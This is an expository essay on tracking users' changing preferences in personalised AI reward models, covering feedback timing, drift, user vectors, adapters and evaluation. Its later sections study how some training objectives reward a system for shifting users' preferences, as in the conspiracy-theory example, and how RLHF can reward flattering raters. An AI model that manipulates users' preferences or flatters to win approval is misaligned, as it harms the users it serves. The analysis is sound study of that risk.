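A developer who asks for feedback can choose when to ask. Ji and Müller (2016), in *Optimal Designs for Longitudinal and Functional Data*, find the dates from which a few readings best recover a person's whole curve. They assume that earlier data have already provided the covariance surface $G$, as in PACE. For a set of candidate dates, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the noisy readings and $g(t)$ the list of covariances between those readings and the curve at time $t$. The best dates maximise

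$$R^2 = \frac{\int g(t)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,g(t)\,dt}{\int G(t,t)\,dt},$$

the share of the variation between people's curves that the readings can explain.

Suppose each person's preference follows a straight line from time −1 to time +1, and that the level at the midpoint and the slope each vary across people with variance 1. Each reading has a noise variance of 1, which makes it about as informative as four evenly matched comparisons. Two readings at the same end explain 40% of the variation in preferences over the period. Two in the middle explain 50%, because they measure the level well but not the slope. One at each end explains 67%.

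In simulations with sparse earlier data, Ji and Müller recovered curves more accurately from three well-chosen dates (average error 1.59) than from four random ones (1.74). They also applied the method to the body mass index of 496 people aged 45 to 70. The best three ages to measure it were 46.5, 58 and 68, which are close to evenly spaced, and the estimated $R^2$ was 95%. Body mass index is probably much steadier and easier to measure than a preference for concise answers, so a few comparisons would explain far less. But evenly spaced dates are a sensible default when a developer has no earlier data.

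The best dates for collecting data depend on the purpose. The method chose days 10, 25 and 26 to predict how many more eggs a fruit fly would lay after day 30. The last two days show how fast egg-laying is declining. A developer would likewise want recent answers to estimate a user's present preference, but would learn little about the direction of change from two sessions a day apart, because single comparisons are so noisy.

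### Scheduled, random and triggered questions

Scheduled questions prevent long gaps but take away most of the user's control over timing. They can be used alongside volunteered feedback. When Gasparini and colleagues added yearly appointments to a simulation with sparse and strongly informative visits, an ordinary mixed model recovered the true treatment effect and trend as well as the joint model did. But if a scheduled question always comes on Monday morning, it measures only what people want on Monday mornings. And if everyone answers on the same three dates, the data contain no information about how preferences on other dates are related.

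Random dates avoid both problems, though some questions will be badly placed. Whether and when people are asked then doesn't depend on their preferences, but they still choose whether to answer. Suppose 60% of satisfied users and 80% of dissatisfied users respond to a random prompt. Then 64% of the answers are positive, which is much closer to the true 70% than the button's 44%. The developer can also bound the true share by assuming first that everyone who stayed silent was dissatisfied, then that they were all satisfied, which gives a range of 42% to 76%. For the voluntary button, the same calculation gives 0.7% to 99.1%.

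Triggered questions arrive when a change seems likely, such as after a user mentions a new job, or when the consequences of an answer become clear, as in BITE's prompts after related emails, so they over-represent those moments. If the system decides when to ask, the developer knows the probability of each question and can compute exact weights to correct for this, provided that every session has some chance of a question. Suppose 5% of sessions follow a life event, and the system asks in 10% of those sessions and 1% of the rest. In 10,000 sessions, it would ask 50 triggered questions and 95 ordinary ones. If everyone answers, the weighted data are about as informative as 105 equally weighted answers for estimating the average preference. Asking 145 questions at random would estimate the average better, but only about seven of them would follow life events.

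Every question also takes the user's time. If 30% of prompts get a response, getting six answered sessions a year takes 20 prompts. Annoyed users may answer carelessly, stop answering or leave, and the questions would then cause the informative dropout they were meant to prevent. A reasonable compromise is a low rate of random questions for everyone, a higher rate after likely changes, and a cap on the total for each user.

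### Records that would show whether timing misleads

A table of dated ratings isn't enough to test for informative timing. Medical research has the same problem. Gasparini and colleagues cite a review in which 86% of studies with irregular visits did not report enough information to judge whether the timing was informative. A developer would need to log:

- every session, including those without feedback, and signs of trouble such as rephrased questions;
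- every request for feedback, whether the user answered it, what triggered it and the probability of asking;
- the version and position of the feedback button that each user saw;
- the last activity of each user, and any account closure.

Unanswered requests for feedback are worth keeping. *USM* (2024) describes a recommendation system that surveys its users and trains a separate model to predict who will submit a survey. It uses these predictions to correct for response bias. To learn who doesn't respond, the model needs data on unanswered surveys as well as completed ones.

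With these logs, the developer can first check whether the rate of response depends on earlier ratings or recent trouble. If it does, timing is at least history-driven. To detect preference-driven timing, the developer needs to compare volunteered ratings with answers to random questions from the same period. If answers to 500 random questions are 70% positive and 160 volunteered ratings are 44% positive, the estimated $\kappa$ is 3, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.1 to 4.3. This works only if nearly everyone answers the random questions. Repeating the comparison every few months would show whether $\kappa$ is changing, which matters more for measuring drift than the exact value of $\kappa$.

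A developer who redesigns a button can keep the old version for a random tenth of users during the transition. If the share of positive feedback rises only among users with the new button, the redesign caused the rise. If it rises equally in both groups, something else caused it, and real drift becomes more likely.

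## Putting a changing preference into a reward model

After finding a change in someone's preference, a developer must decide which part of the reward model to update, if any. The simplest choice is to update nothing. In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept that preferences evolve but assume that they stay the same for long enough in many uses, such as education, dialogue and personalised writing. Their system reads a user's history once and writes a short summary in ordinary language. Any language model can then use the summary, including commercial models with closed weights, and it takes up as little as a tenth of the prompt space that the history would.

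They assume this stability without testing it. The assumption is reasonable for a few weeks if preferences drift as fast as in the worked example, where drift adds a variance of 0.01 a day. An estimated log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.7 has a variance of 0.49, which drift takes 49 days to double. A tutoring system for a two-week course can ignore drift, but over a year drift would add more than seven times the original variance. Surveys of attitudes suggest that a random walk exaggerates change over such long periods, so a summary may stay accurate for longer than these figures imply. Developers still need to store the date of each summary to know how old it is.

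### A user vector that changes with time

*LoRe* (2025) describes a reward model with a shared part and a personal part. The shared part is a set of reward functions learned from everyone's comparisons. The personal part is a *user vector*, a short list of weights that can be learned from a handful of comparisons. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) writes the probability that user $i$ prefers answer $y^+$ to $y^-$ as

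$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big((e^+ - e^-)^{\top} V w_i\big).$$

Here $e^+$ and $e^-$ are lists of numbers with which a language model describes the two answers, the matrix $V$ turns each list into $K$ scores, and $w_i$ contains the user's weights on those scores. Neither paper lets the weights depend on time, but doing so requires only a date:

$$r_i(x,y,t) = e(x,y)^{\top} V\, w_i(t).$$

Suppose a model scores answers for brevity and warmth. A user's weight on brevity is 1.1 in January and −1.1 in May, while the weight on warmth stays at 0.5. One answer scores 1 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and another scores 0 for brevity and 1 for warmth. The change in the brevity weight alone lowers the user's chance of choosing the first answer from 65% to 17%.

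Adjusting only a few numbers suits sparse feedback because each comparison provides little information. If the pairs differ in $K$ unrelated respects, each with variance 1, the typical error in a predicted log-odds after $n$ comparisons is at best about $2\sqrt{K/n}$. For 24 comparisons, that is 0.4 with one weight and 1.0 with six. Without a prior, 24 comparisons can't determine more than 24 weights, and retraining the whole model on one person's answers would adjust billions. The random-walk filter can track a user vector in the same way as a single log-odds. A comparison of two recipes can then improve predictions about emails, since recipes and emails both vary in length.

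The vector can only represent tastes that $V$ covers. If users start to care about something new, such as whether an answer cites its sources, the developer has to retrain the shared part with data from many people.

A second vector can separate lasting changes from temporary ones. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) gives each user a long-term vector that is never reset and a short-term one that decays from turn to turn and restarts with each session. The sum of the two vectors determines which stored notes about the user are shown to the language model. This structure fits the evidence that people often depart temporarily from a settled view. However, the long-term vector doesn't change while the user is silent, no matter how long that lasts.

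### Other ways to store a change

*COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives each user ten *virtual tokens*, lists of numbers that the language model processes before the prompt as if they were words. For the main model, which has 1.7 billion weights, this is about 20,000 numbers per user. Training adjusts these numbers to predict what the user will write about an answer and how they will score it. When the user gives no feedback, the predicted score serves as the reward, so training can continue.

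Training on predicted scores helps when feedback is sparse but is risky after a preference changes. Until the user comments again, the predicted scores reflect the old preference, and training reinforces it. The predictions are also imprecise. In a test with 423 pairs of answers that the simulated users scored differently, the predicted scores matched the users' ordering in 49% of pairs, reversed it in 18% and tied in the rest.

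Another option is to give each user a small change to the model's weights. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), this change is the product of a shared matrix and a personal one, so the weights change along the same directions for every user but by different amounts. *SPRInG* trains a separate set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each user. Each adapter takes 6 to 12 megabytes. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids training for each user. Its shared network takes the user's latest interactions and a stored state of 8.7 megabytes, then produces a new state and a new adapter. *WASP* updates them only when a running sum of the personalised model's prediction errors, similar to the one in CUSUM, passes a threshold.

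A reward model can also adapt at the moment of use. The usual way is to put a user's past comparisons in the prompt, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found that models largely ignored which answer the user had chosen. When they swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the models changed only 14% of the predictions that had been correct. Their own method adjusts some of the model's weights just before it scores a new answer:

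$$W_u = W_0 + \eta \sum_i v\,(k_i^+ - k_i^-)^{\top}.$$

$W_0$ contains the shared weights, $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ summarise the chosen and rejected answers in comparison $i$, $v$ points towards higher reward, and $\eta$ sets the step size. With this method, swapping the labels changed 78% of the correct predictions. Accuracy rose from 53% with comparisons in the prompt to 75% on one set of simulated users, and from 60% to 64% on another. The method was also about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

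The sum gives every comparison the same weight whatever its date. If all 24 pairs in the worked example differed in the same way, the 12 concise and 12 detailed choices would cancel out and leave the shared model. Multiplying each term by a discount factor of 0.97 per day of age would instead leave a net 3.5 choices in favour of detail on day 120. After another 60 days without feedback, that net would shrink to 0.6, and the reward would move back towards the shared model. Wang and colleagues did not test discounting or any other response to drift.

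Finally, a system can forecast the next user vector. *LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares each of a user's past product reviews with what similar people had already written about the same product, and treats the difference as the user's state at that review. A small network forecasts the next state from the sequence of these states and passes it to an unchanged language model as one virtual token.

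They also analyse when forecasting should help. If the state moves a distance $g$ per review and each observed state has noise variance $s^2$, the expected squared errors in predicting state $T$ are

$$\text{average of past states: } \frac{T^2g^2}{4} + \frac{s^2}{T-1}, \qquad \text{latest state: } g^2 + s^2.$$

The median book reviewer in the data has 18 past reviews. With that many, the average is more accurate if $g$ is less than about a tenth of $s$. Extending a straight line through the states removes the error from steady drift, but it has more than four times the noise variance of the average. The forecast depends on the order of the reviews but not their dates, so it is the same whether the next review comes tomorrow or in a year.

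### Real histories and simulated changes

Cao and colleagues simulated changing preferences by replacing each simulated user with another after 51 interactions while keeping the virtual tokens. Scores fell slightly and soon recovered. In a harder test, the new users also asked about different subjects, such as music instead of travel, and scores fell further before recovering. Replacing the whole person changes many preferences at once, so the change is unusually large but also easier to notice. *PEARL* (2026) simulates drift by reversing some users' rewards and acknowledges that real drift is typically gradual.

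*SPRInG* includes a similar test with real people's writing. For 20 researchers, it replaced the third and fourth of five periods with another researcher's abstracts, then switched back. The system's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap between generated and actual text, stayed within 0.007 of its score without the switch. But the system trained on the first 90% of each period before it was tested on the last 10%. The result therefore shows that the system recovers given enough new data, and doesn't measure how many unsuitable answers a user would receive in the meantime.

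The main tests of SPRInG, WASP and LATTE use real, dated histories. In *SPRInG*, the star ratings in the first and last fifths of reviewers' histories differed 2.7 times as much as those in random parts of the same histories. This is evidence that preferences change over time, though ratings may also change because people buy different products. The next table compares a fixed user state with one that is updated or forecast.

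| Test | Change | Fixed state | Updated or forecast state |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, product reviews (ROUGE-1) | Real history | 0.329 | 0.336 |
| WASP, research abstracts (ROUGE-1) | Real history | 0.401 | 0.405 |
| WASP, reversed film tastes (accuracy) | Simulated | 1% | 100% |
| LATTE, product reviews (ROUGE-L) | Real history | 0.240 | 0.259 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The gains on real histories are small, and tracking drift may not have produced all of them. WASP's fixed state used only the first batch of at most eight items, so the updated state had both more data and newer data. Shuffling the order of each history would help separate these two effects.

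The film test used invented users who liked or disliked whole genres and sometimes reversed their views. Xie and colleagues trained WASP on 96,000 such histories, so it could learn to always go by the latest rating. With real users, a model that did this would also change its predictions in response to careless answers. An adapter retrained on both the old and new ratings got 51% of the reversed tastes right, because two old ratings contradicted two new ones.

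LATTE's comparison is fairer because its fixed state averages the same past states that the forecast uses. The latest state alone scored 0.222, lower than the averaged state, which suggests that noise between reviews outweighs drift. But LATTE kept only about a fifth to a quarter of Amazon reviewers, those with enough reviews and comparable peers, so its result does not cover people with very sparse histories.

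Reviews and abstracts show how people write, which may differ from how they want a chatbot to write. None of these tests tracked how real people's preferences between AI answers change.

### When to stop trusting a stored reward

Suppose the current estimate is −1.1, in favour of detail, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The chance that the user prefers concise answers is then about 6%. After 60 days without feedback, drift has added 0.6 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation to 1.04 and that chance to about 15%. The expected reward is still −1.1, so a policy that maximises expected reward will answer exactly as before. The developer needs to pass on the uncertainty along with the reward and decide how the system should respond to it.

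One way is to give each stored reward an expiry date. Let $m$ be the estimate, $V_0$ its variance at the last feedback and $q$ the drift variance per day. The chance of a wrong sign reaches 20% after

$$\frac{(m/0.84)^2 - V_0}{q}$$

days, where 0.84 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 20% in one tail of a normal distribution. For this user, that is 122 days. An estimate twice as strong would last 634 days, while drift five times as fast would shorten the original 122 days to 24. A single expiry period for all users would therefore discard some preferences too early and keep others too long.

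When a reward expires, the system could ask the user. If people name their current preference correctly 95% of the time, following their reply reduces the chance of a wrong choice to 5%. The chance falls by less than one percentage point on the day of the last feedback, but by about ten points after 60 days. Asking is worthwhile when the answer will affect many later responses, and less so before a single short reply.

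**Acting cautiously** avoids interrupting the user. The system might give a short answer and offer more detail, so the user can correct a mistake with one click. It could also require the estimate to be more than one standard deviation from zero before it departs from a neutral style. This user would then keep getting detailed answers for 72 days after the last feedback. Caution can slow learning, though, if the system stops showing the alternatives that would reveal a change. In a simulation in *PREFER*, a version that chose what to show partly at random adapted better to a changed preference than one that did not.

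The third response, **falling back on the population**, works best for new users. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses typical user profiles to predict the preferences of people who have given little feedback. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) starts its estimate of each new student's preferences from a distribution learned from earlier students. Its method removed 44–48% of the avoidable loss over 24 questions, compared with showing random pairs of teaching styles. The students were simulated, and their preferences did not change within a session.

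A returning user is different because their old feedback is still informative. If most people like concise answers, switching this user to the majority's choice after 60 days would be wrong about 85% of the time. It is better to move the estimate only part of the way, and towards the user's own long-run level if there is enough data to estimate one. When feedback expires, the system should ask the user a question or be more cautious, and keep the old feedback on record.

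### When the policy lags behind the reward

Even a perfectly updated reward model doesn't change the chatbot's answers until the developer retrains the policy on it. In the standard method, the policy's log-odds of giving a concise answer equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy gives concise answers half the time and $\beta = 0.5$. A policy trained on January's reward difference of 1.1 gives concise answers 90% of the time. When the difference becomes −1.1 in May, the rate should fall to 10%, but it stays at 90% until the developer retrains the policy. If retraining happens every three months, a change in preference takes an average of 45 days to affect the answers, plus the time needed to detect it.

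As with NS-DPO, the reference policy can also bring back the old preference. If the developer retrains with the January policy as the reference, the January and May rewards cancel out, and the best policy gives concise answers 50% of the time. Cao and colleagues avoid this by always measuring the penalty relative to the original model.

A developer can shorten the lag by training the policy to take a user vector as input, so that an updated vector affects the next answer. The developer can also generate several answers and use the current reward model to choose one, which requires no retraining but takes more computation for each reply.

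### Random splits hide drift

Developers often test a reward model on a random held-out sample of comparisons. Suppose a user chooses concise answers 75% of the time over 80 comparisons, then 25% of the time over the next 20. The table shows the expected accuracy of two simple predictions.

| Prediction | Random sample of all answers | Answers after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Always concise | 65% | 25% |
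| Always detailed | 35% | 75% |

A developer who relied on the random sample would choose the outdated model. A random split also lets a model that uses dates train on answers given after the ones it is tested on, which can't happen when the model is in use.

In a forward-in-time test, a model trains only on earlier feedback and predicts what comes next. Xie and colleagues predict each batch of reviews before adding it to the history. The cutoff has to apply to other people's data too. When Li and colleagues let LATTE use reviews that similar people wrote later, its ROUGE-L score on books rose from 0.265 to 0.272, but the share of eight-word sequences copied from those people's reviews also rose, from 1.8% to 5.8%.

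Results should also be reported separately for changed and unchanged preferences, as in *HorizonBench*. If 90% of preferences are unchanged, a model that never updates can score well overall while failing on every preference that changed.

### A comparison that could settle the choice

The most useful evidence would come from a study in which several hundred people compare AI answers on irregular dates for at least six months. Every method would use the same description of the answers and predict all the comparisons in a session from earlier sessions. The study would compare a fixed user vector, a discounted one, a random-walk filter, a personal adapter, adaptation at the time of use and a forecast. It would also include a model with no personal part, to test whether personalisation helps.

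Researchers should score the predicted probabilities as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone doesn't measure whether a method becomes less certain when feedback stops. They should also report results by the number of earlier comparisons and the length of the gap before each session. They could also break results down by how much users' preferences drift. *MEMOIR* (2026) divides Amazon users into low, medium and high drift groups according to changes in what they buy, how they rate it and how much of it is new. With sparse feedback, however, noise alone could put someone in the high-drift group, so researchers should form the groups from data before the test period and check whether the groups predict later change.

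If two methods make different predictions for 10% of the test comparisons, detecting a difference of two percentage points in accuracy takes about 2,000 comparisons, or more if many come from the same people. The researchers should then retrain the methods with the dates of each person's earlier feedback shuffled. If a method predicts later sessions just as well with shuffled dates, its advantage comes from having more data about each person, and a fixed vector re-estimated from the full history may be enough. If the correct dates help, the results by gap length would show whether forecasting improves on a filter.

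## Whether an AI system should follow every change

Even when a change in preference is real and the estimate of it is accurate, the developer still has to decide whether the system should act on it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Both requests are clear, so better estimation would not help the developer decide which one the assistant should follow. Discounting old feedback would favour the fast food request, but only because discounting is designed to give recent feedback more weight.

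Most changes are easier to handle. A user who preferred concise answers in January and detailed ones in May probably had no objection in January to getting detailed answers later, if that was what they would want by then, so the system can follow the change. Changes are harder to handle when the user had an earlier view about what they should get later, as Alice did, or when the system itself caused the change.

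### One action judged by two selves

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of world states, and $A$ is the set of actions the system can take. $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything in the person's mind that affects how they judge an action, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. The transition function $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ moves the world from $s$ to $s'$ and the person from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so a single step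 can have several rewards, including rewards from cognitive states the person is not in at the time. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. His two selves disagree about both actions:

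| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Judged by the changed Bob | −100 | +100 |

An intuitive objective is to score each step by Bob's preferences at the time and add up the rewards. Over $H$ rounds, leaving him alone earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 in the first round, when he still has his original preferences, and +100 in each later round, for a total of $100H - 200$. This total is larger from three rounds onwards, and over ten rounds it is 800 against 100. The objective therefore rewards the system for changing Bob's preferences, even though the system estimates them perfectly at every step.

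Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple settings in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If the average reward available after the change is higher than any available without it, the best plan for a system that looks far enough ahead is to cause the change. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

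### Eight objectives and their failures

The paper compares eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best plan for Bob over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The self that exists at each step | Change him |
| Final | The self at the end, judging every step | Change him |
| Initial | The self at the start, judging every step | Leave him alone |
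| Privileged | One self that the designer selects | Depends on the selection |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would have had without the system | Leave him alone |
| Constrained | The present self, but the system may not alter how his preferences evolve | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The present self, one step ahead | Leave him alone |
| Unanimous | Every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Leave him alone |

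The final objective is especially risky because it rewards changing Bob even if there is only one round. Carroll and colleagues say it resembles standard RLHF, in which raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can score well by winning the rater over, for example with flattery.

Several of the objectives that protect Bob fail in other examples. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his reward function, the initial objective keeps him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. A system that ignores later preferences can still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he knows it may not make him happy. A system that serves this initial ambition pushes him into a life he comes to dislike and then keeps him there. The natural-shifts objective fails here too, because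 he would have kept his ambition without the system. The myopic objective fails with clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later.

The constrained and unanimous objectives avoid harmful influence in these examples, but often by doing nothing. Diana is tired and on the sofa, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. The paper gives her the same numbers as Bob, so the unanimous objective does not allow the trainer to nudge her. Any formula that uses only these numbers and allows the nudge must also allow the conspiracy theories in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can either restrict a system to benefits that no self disputes, and risk making it useless, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk deciding wrongly.

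A richer model might distinguish changes caused by deception from those caused by exercise if it recorded how each change came about. The paper acknowledges that its reward functions cannot directly express a person's preferences about how their own preferences change.

### Whose judgement should count

There is a strong case for following **the latest preference**, because the present person has to live with the result. Refusing Alice her meal overrides an adult's clear request. Bob's case mainly counts against systems that plan for future satisfaction, since a system that only carries out today's request has less reason to change tomorrow's. But if the system always follows the latest preference, Alice has no way to protect herself from a temptation she foresaw.

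**The considered preference** is the one a person would hold if they were calm and well informed. It might favour Alice's health and Diana's exercise without favouring Bob's conspiracy theories. However, nobody has full information when giving feedback, and Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that behaviour alone is not generally enough to separate a person's goals from their biases. The developer would have to decide which preferences count as considered, and could easily mistake their own values for the user's better judgement.

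The **unanimous objective** gives each of a person's selves a veto over what the system does. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a less demanding rule, a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves. If the original Bob has weight $w$ and the changed Bob $1-w$, leaving him alone is worth $110w - 100$ per round and showing him conspiracy theories is worth $100 - 200w$. The system should leave him alone only if the original Bob has more than about 65% of the weight.

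Such an average requires both selves' rewards to be on the same scale, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't ensure. If the changed Bob answers with half as much random variation, his fitted utilities double, although he cares no more than before. It is also unclear why the changed Bob's preferences should count at all in deciding whether to create him.

**Leaving the choice to the person** avoids some of this. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a small deployment in which users could switch between standard recommendations and a more diverse ranking. They clicked on 65.4% of the standard recommendations, 3.3 percentage points more than with the diverse ranking, yet they valued being able to choose diversity and changed their settings 248 times. But giving Alice control of the settings doesn't determine whether her earlier or later self should decide. She could choose in advance whether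 a later request should cancel the rule at once, after a day's delay or not at all. Her earlier self would then have authority over her later self, with the consent she gave when making that choice.

Developers could combine any of these positions with a limit on influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that preferences naturally change but would cap how far and how fast a system may shift them. It notes that the right baseline depends on culture and a person's stage of development. A cap only on how far preferences shift would restrict a good tutor as much as a manipulator who shifted them equally far.

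### Learning or fatigue

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection and experience, and ignore changes due to fatigue, lapses of attention or bias. The two kinds are hard to tell apart from choices alone. Some participants in their kidney study, for example, came to rely on fewer features. This could have been because they were tired, in which case the system should follow their earlier, more careful choices, or because they were working out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones.

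The less consistent participants present a similar problem. If their preferences are still forming, the researchers suggest asking more questions and waiting. If they prefer to weigh each case afresh, the system could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies. Developers cannot settle such questions from choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues want them to ask people for their reasons as well.

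A better design could make the two explanations predict different choices, but more choices of the same kind would not help. Tiredness should build up during a session and lift after a rest, while learning should persist. In the kidney study, the simplification continued across sessions about two days apart, which counts against ordinary tiredness but not against growing boredom with the task. Randomly assigning half the participants to much shorter sessions would test both.

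Knowing what caused a preference to change doesn't show that the change is legitimate. Someone might reflect carefully and still stop considering a factor that most people regard as morally essential. The reasons people give for a change can also be rationalisations.

### When the tracker shapes the user

People's choices depend partly on what a system has already shown them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a repeated choice may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both, and that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. Trajectory methods that use only the answers and their dates would count changes caused by the system as the user's own drift.

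Let $\theta(t)$ again be one user's log-odds of preferring concise answers, and let $x_t$ be 1 in weeks when the chatbot answers concisely and 0 when it answers in detail. A simple model is

$$\theta(t+1) = \theta(t) + d + c\,x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $d$ is natural drift per week, $c$ is the effect of exposure and $\varepsilon_t$ is random movement. If the chatbot always answers concisely, the data reveal only the sum $d + c$. A rise of 0.1 per week could be entirely natural or entirely the chatbot's doing, and a million more users with the same exposure would only measure the sum more precisely. A chatbot that adapts to each user doesn't solve the problem, because people who already like brevity may also drift differently by themselves.

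Randomly assigning users to different mixes of answers can show how much the answers change their preferences. Suppose that over three months, users who always get concise answers move by 0.5 towards concision, and users who get a random mixture move by 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is the effect of the extra concise answers. An experiment with about 130 users per group would have an 80% chance of detecting this effect if each user made 16 evenly matched comparisons at the start and 16 at the end, and if real changes varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.5.

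The remaining 0.2 isn't necessarily natural, since both groups used the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how preferences would have evolved if the system had done nothing. Estimating that requires data from people who don't use the system, or from users before they started. Surveys like the one behind *HorizonBench*, which tracked everyday tastes independently of any particular assistant, could help estimate the natural rate of change.

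### Evidence from feeds

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) show in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* why data from before people start using a system matter. In 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. According to a summary in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed.

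Switching a system off therefore doesn't necessarily restore the preferences people would have had without it. A developer who compared current users with a group whose algorithm had just been switched off would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that there had never been one. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) notes that earlier experiments, including some with Meta, found little change in attitudes after the algorithm was switched off. X's algorithm changed opinions on current issues but not party identification, and a University of St.Gallen summary suggests that deeper political identities may take longer to shift.

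Other evidence suggests that tastes can persist when a feed changes. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied eight million users of an Indian video platform and replaced the personalised feed with random content for two million of them. Over a month, those two million viewed 27% fewer toxic posts, but their probability of sharing a toxic post they had viewed rose by 18%. A survey found no difference in political attitudes and ruled out changes as small as five percentage points. Kalra concludes that existing tastes mostly drive behaviour. But this experiment also switched an algorithm off for existing users, so it cannot show whether the feed had shaped their tastes earlier.

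Lasting changes in behaviour don't always mean that preferences have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform increased engagement even after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommendation algorithm learned from the behaviour the campaign induced, updated its estimate of what users wanted, and changed what it showed them. Engagement could therefore have stayed higher even if users' tastes had not changed.

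### Evidence from assistants

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect appeared regardless of which partner people had originally preferred.

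Random assignment shows that the partner made a difference, but we need people's earlier answers to tell which partner changed their minds. In the group assigned to AI, about 68% had already preferred AI, and that share hardly rose. In the group assigned to a human, the share preferring AI fell from 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people warming to human listeners, although the two questions differed slightly, since the first was about a past experience and the second about a future one.

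Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. The table shows the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues.

| Assigned topics | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The non-personal group suggests that little of the increase in the other groups was natural drift. However, the personal and non-personal groups already differed by 11 points before the trial. If the groups were about equal in size, that gap is more than three standard errors, which random assignment alone is unlikely to produce. The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so dropout and exclusions may have made the groups less comparable. The difference in final preferences remained after adjustment for initial preferences.

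In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, random assignment to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate study, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. These users' demand for companionship grew while their engagement ratings fell, so a developer who wanted to serve their new preference would have to choose which of the two to follow.

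Ordinary user logs cannot separate caused drift from natural drift this well, but large platforms could run such experiments. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix that randomly promoted different kinds of titles to eight groups of about a million users each. The experiment measured what people chose to watch but not whether their tastes changed. Surveying a sample of each group before the experiment and again some months afterward would also show changes in taste.

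### What experiments can and cannot decide

Experiments could determine how much a system changes people's preferences, whether the change lasts after exposure ends, and whether fatigue explains a simpler pattern of choices. They could also test whether people still endorse a change after learning how the system contributed to it. The results would be useful evidence about people's considered preferences, but not conclusive, because someone whose preferences have changed would probably approve of the change.

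Even with perfect measurements, people would still disagree about whether an AI system should follow some preference changes. After five minutes with an AI, participants in the experiments by Shi and colleagues rated its emotional support higher than they had expected. This could be a legitimate correction of a mistaken belief or a first step away from human company. Whether Alice's earlier request should bind her later self is also a question of values, as is how much usefulness to give up to avoid unwanted influence. Developers who don't address these questions still answer them through technical settings. A reward model trained once and never updated favours the user's initial preferences, steeply discounting older feedback favours the latest ones, and a long planning horizon can make it worthwhile for the system to change the user.
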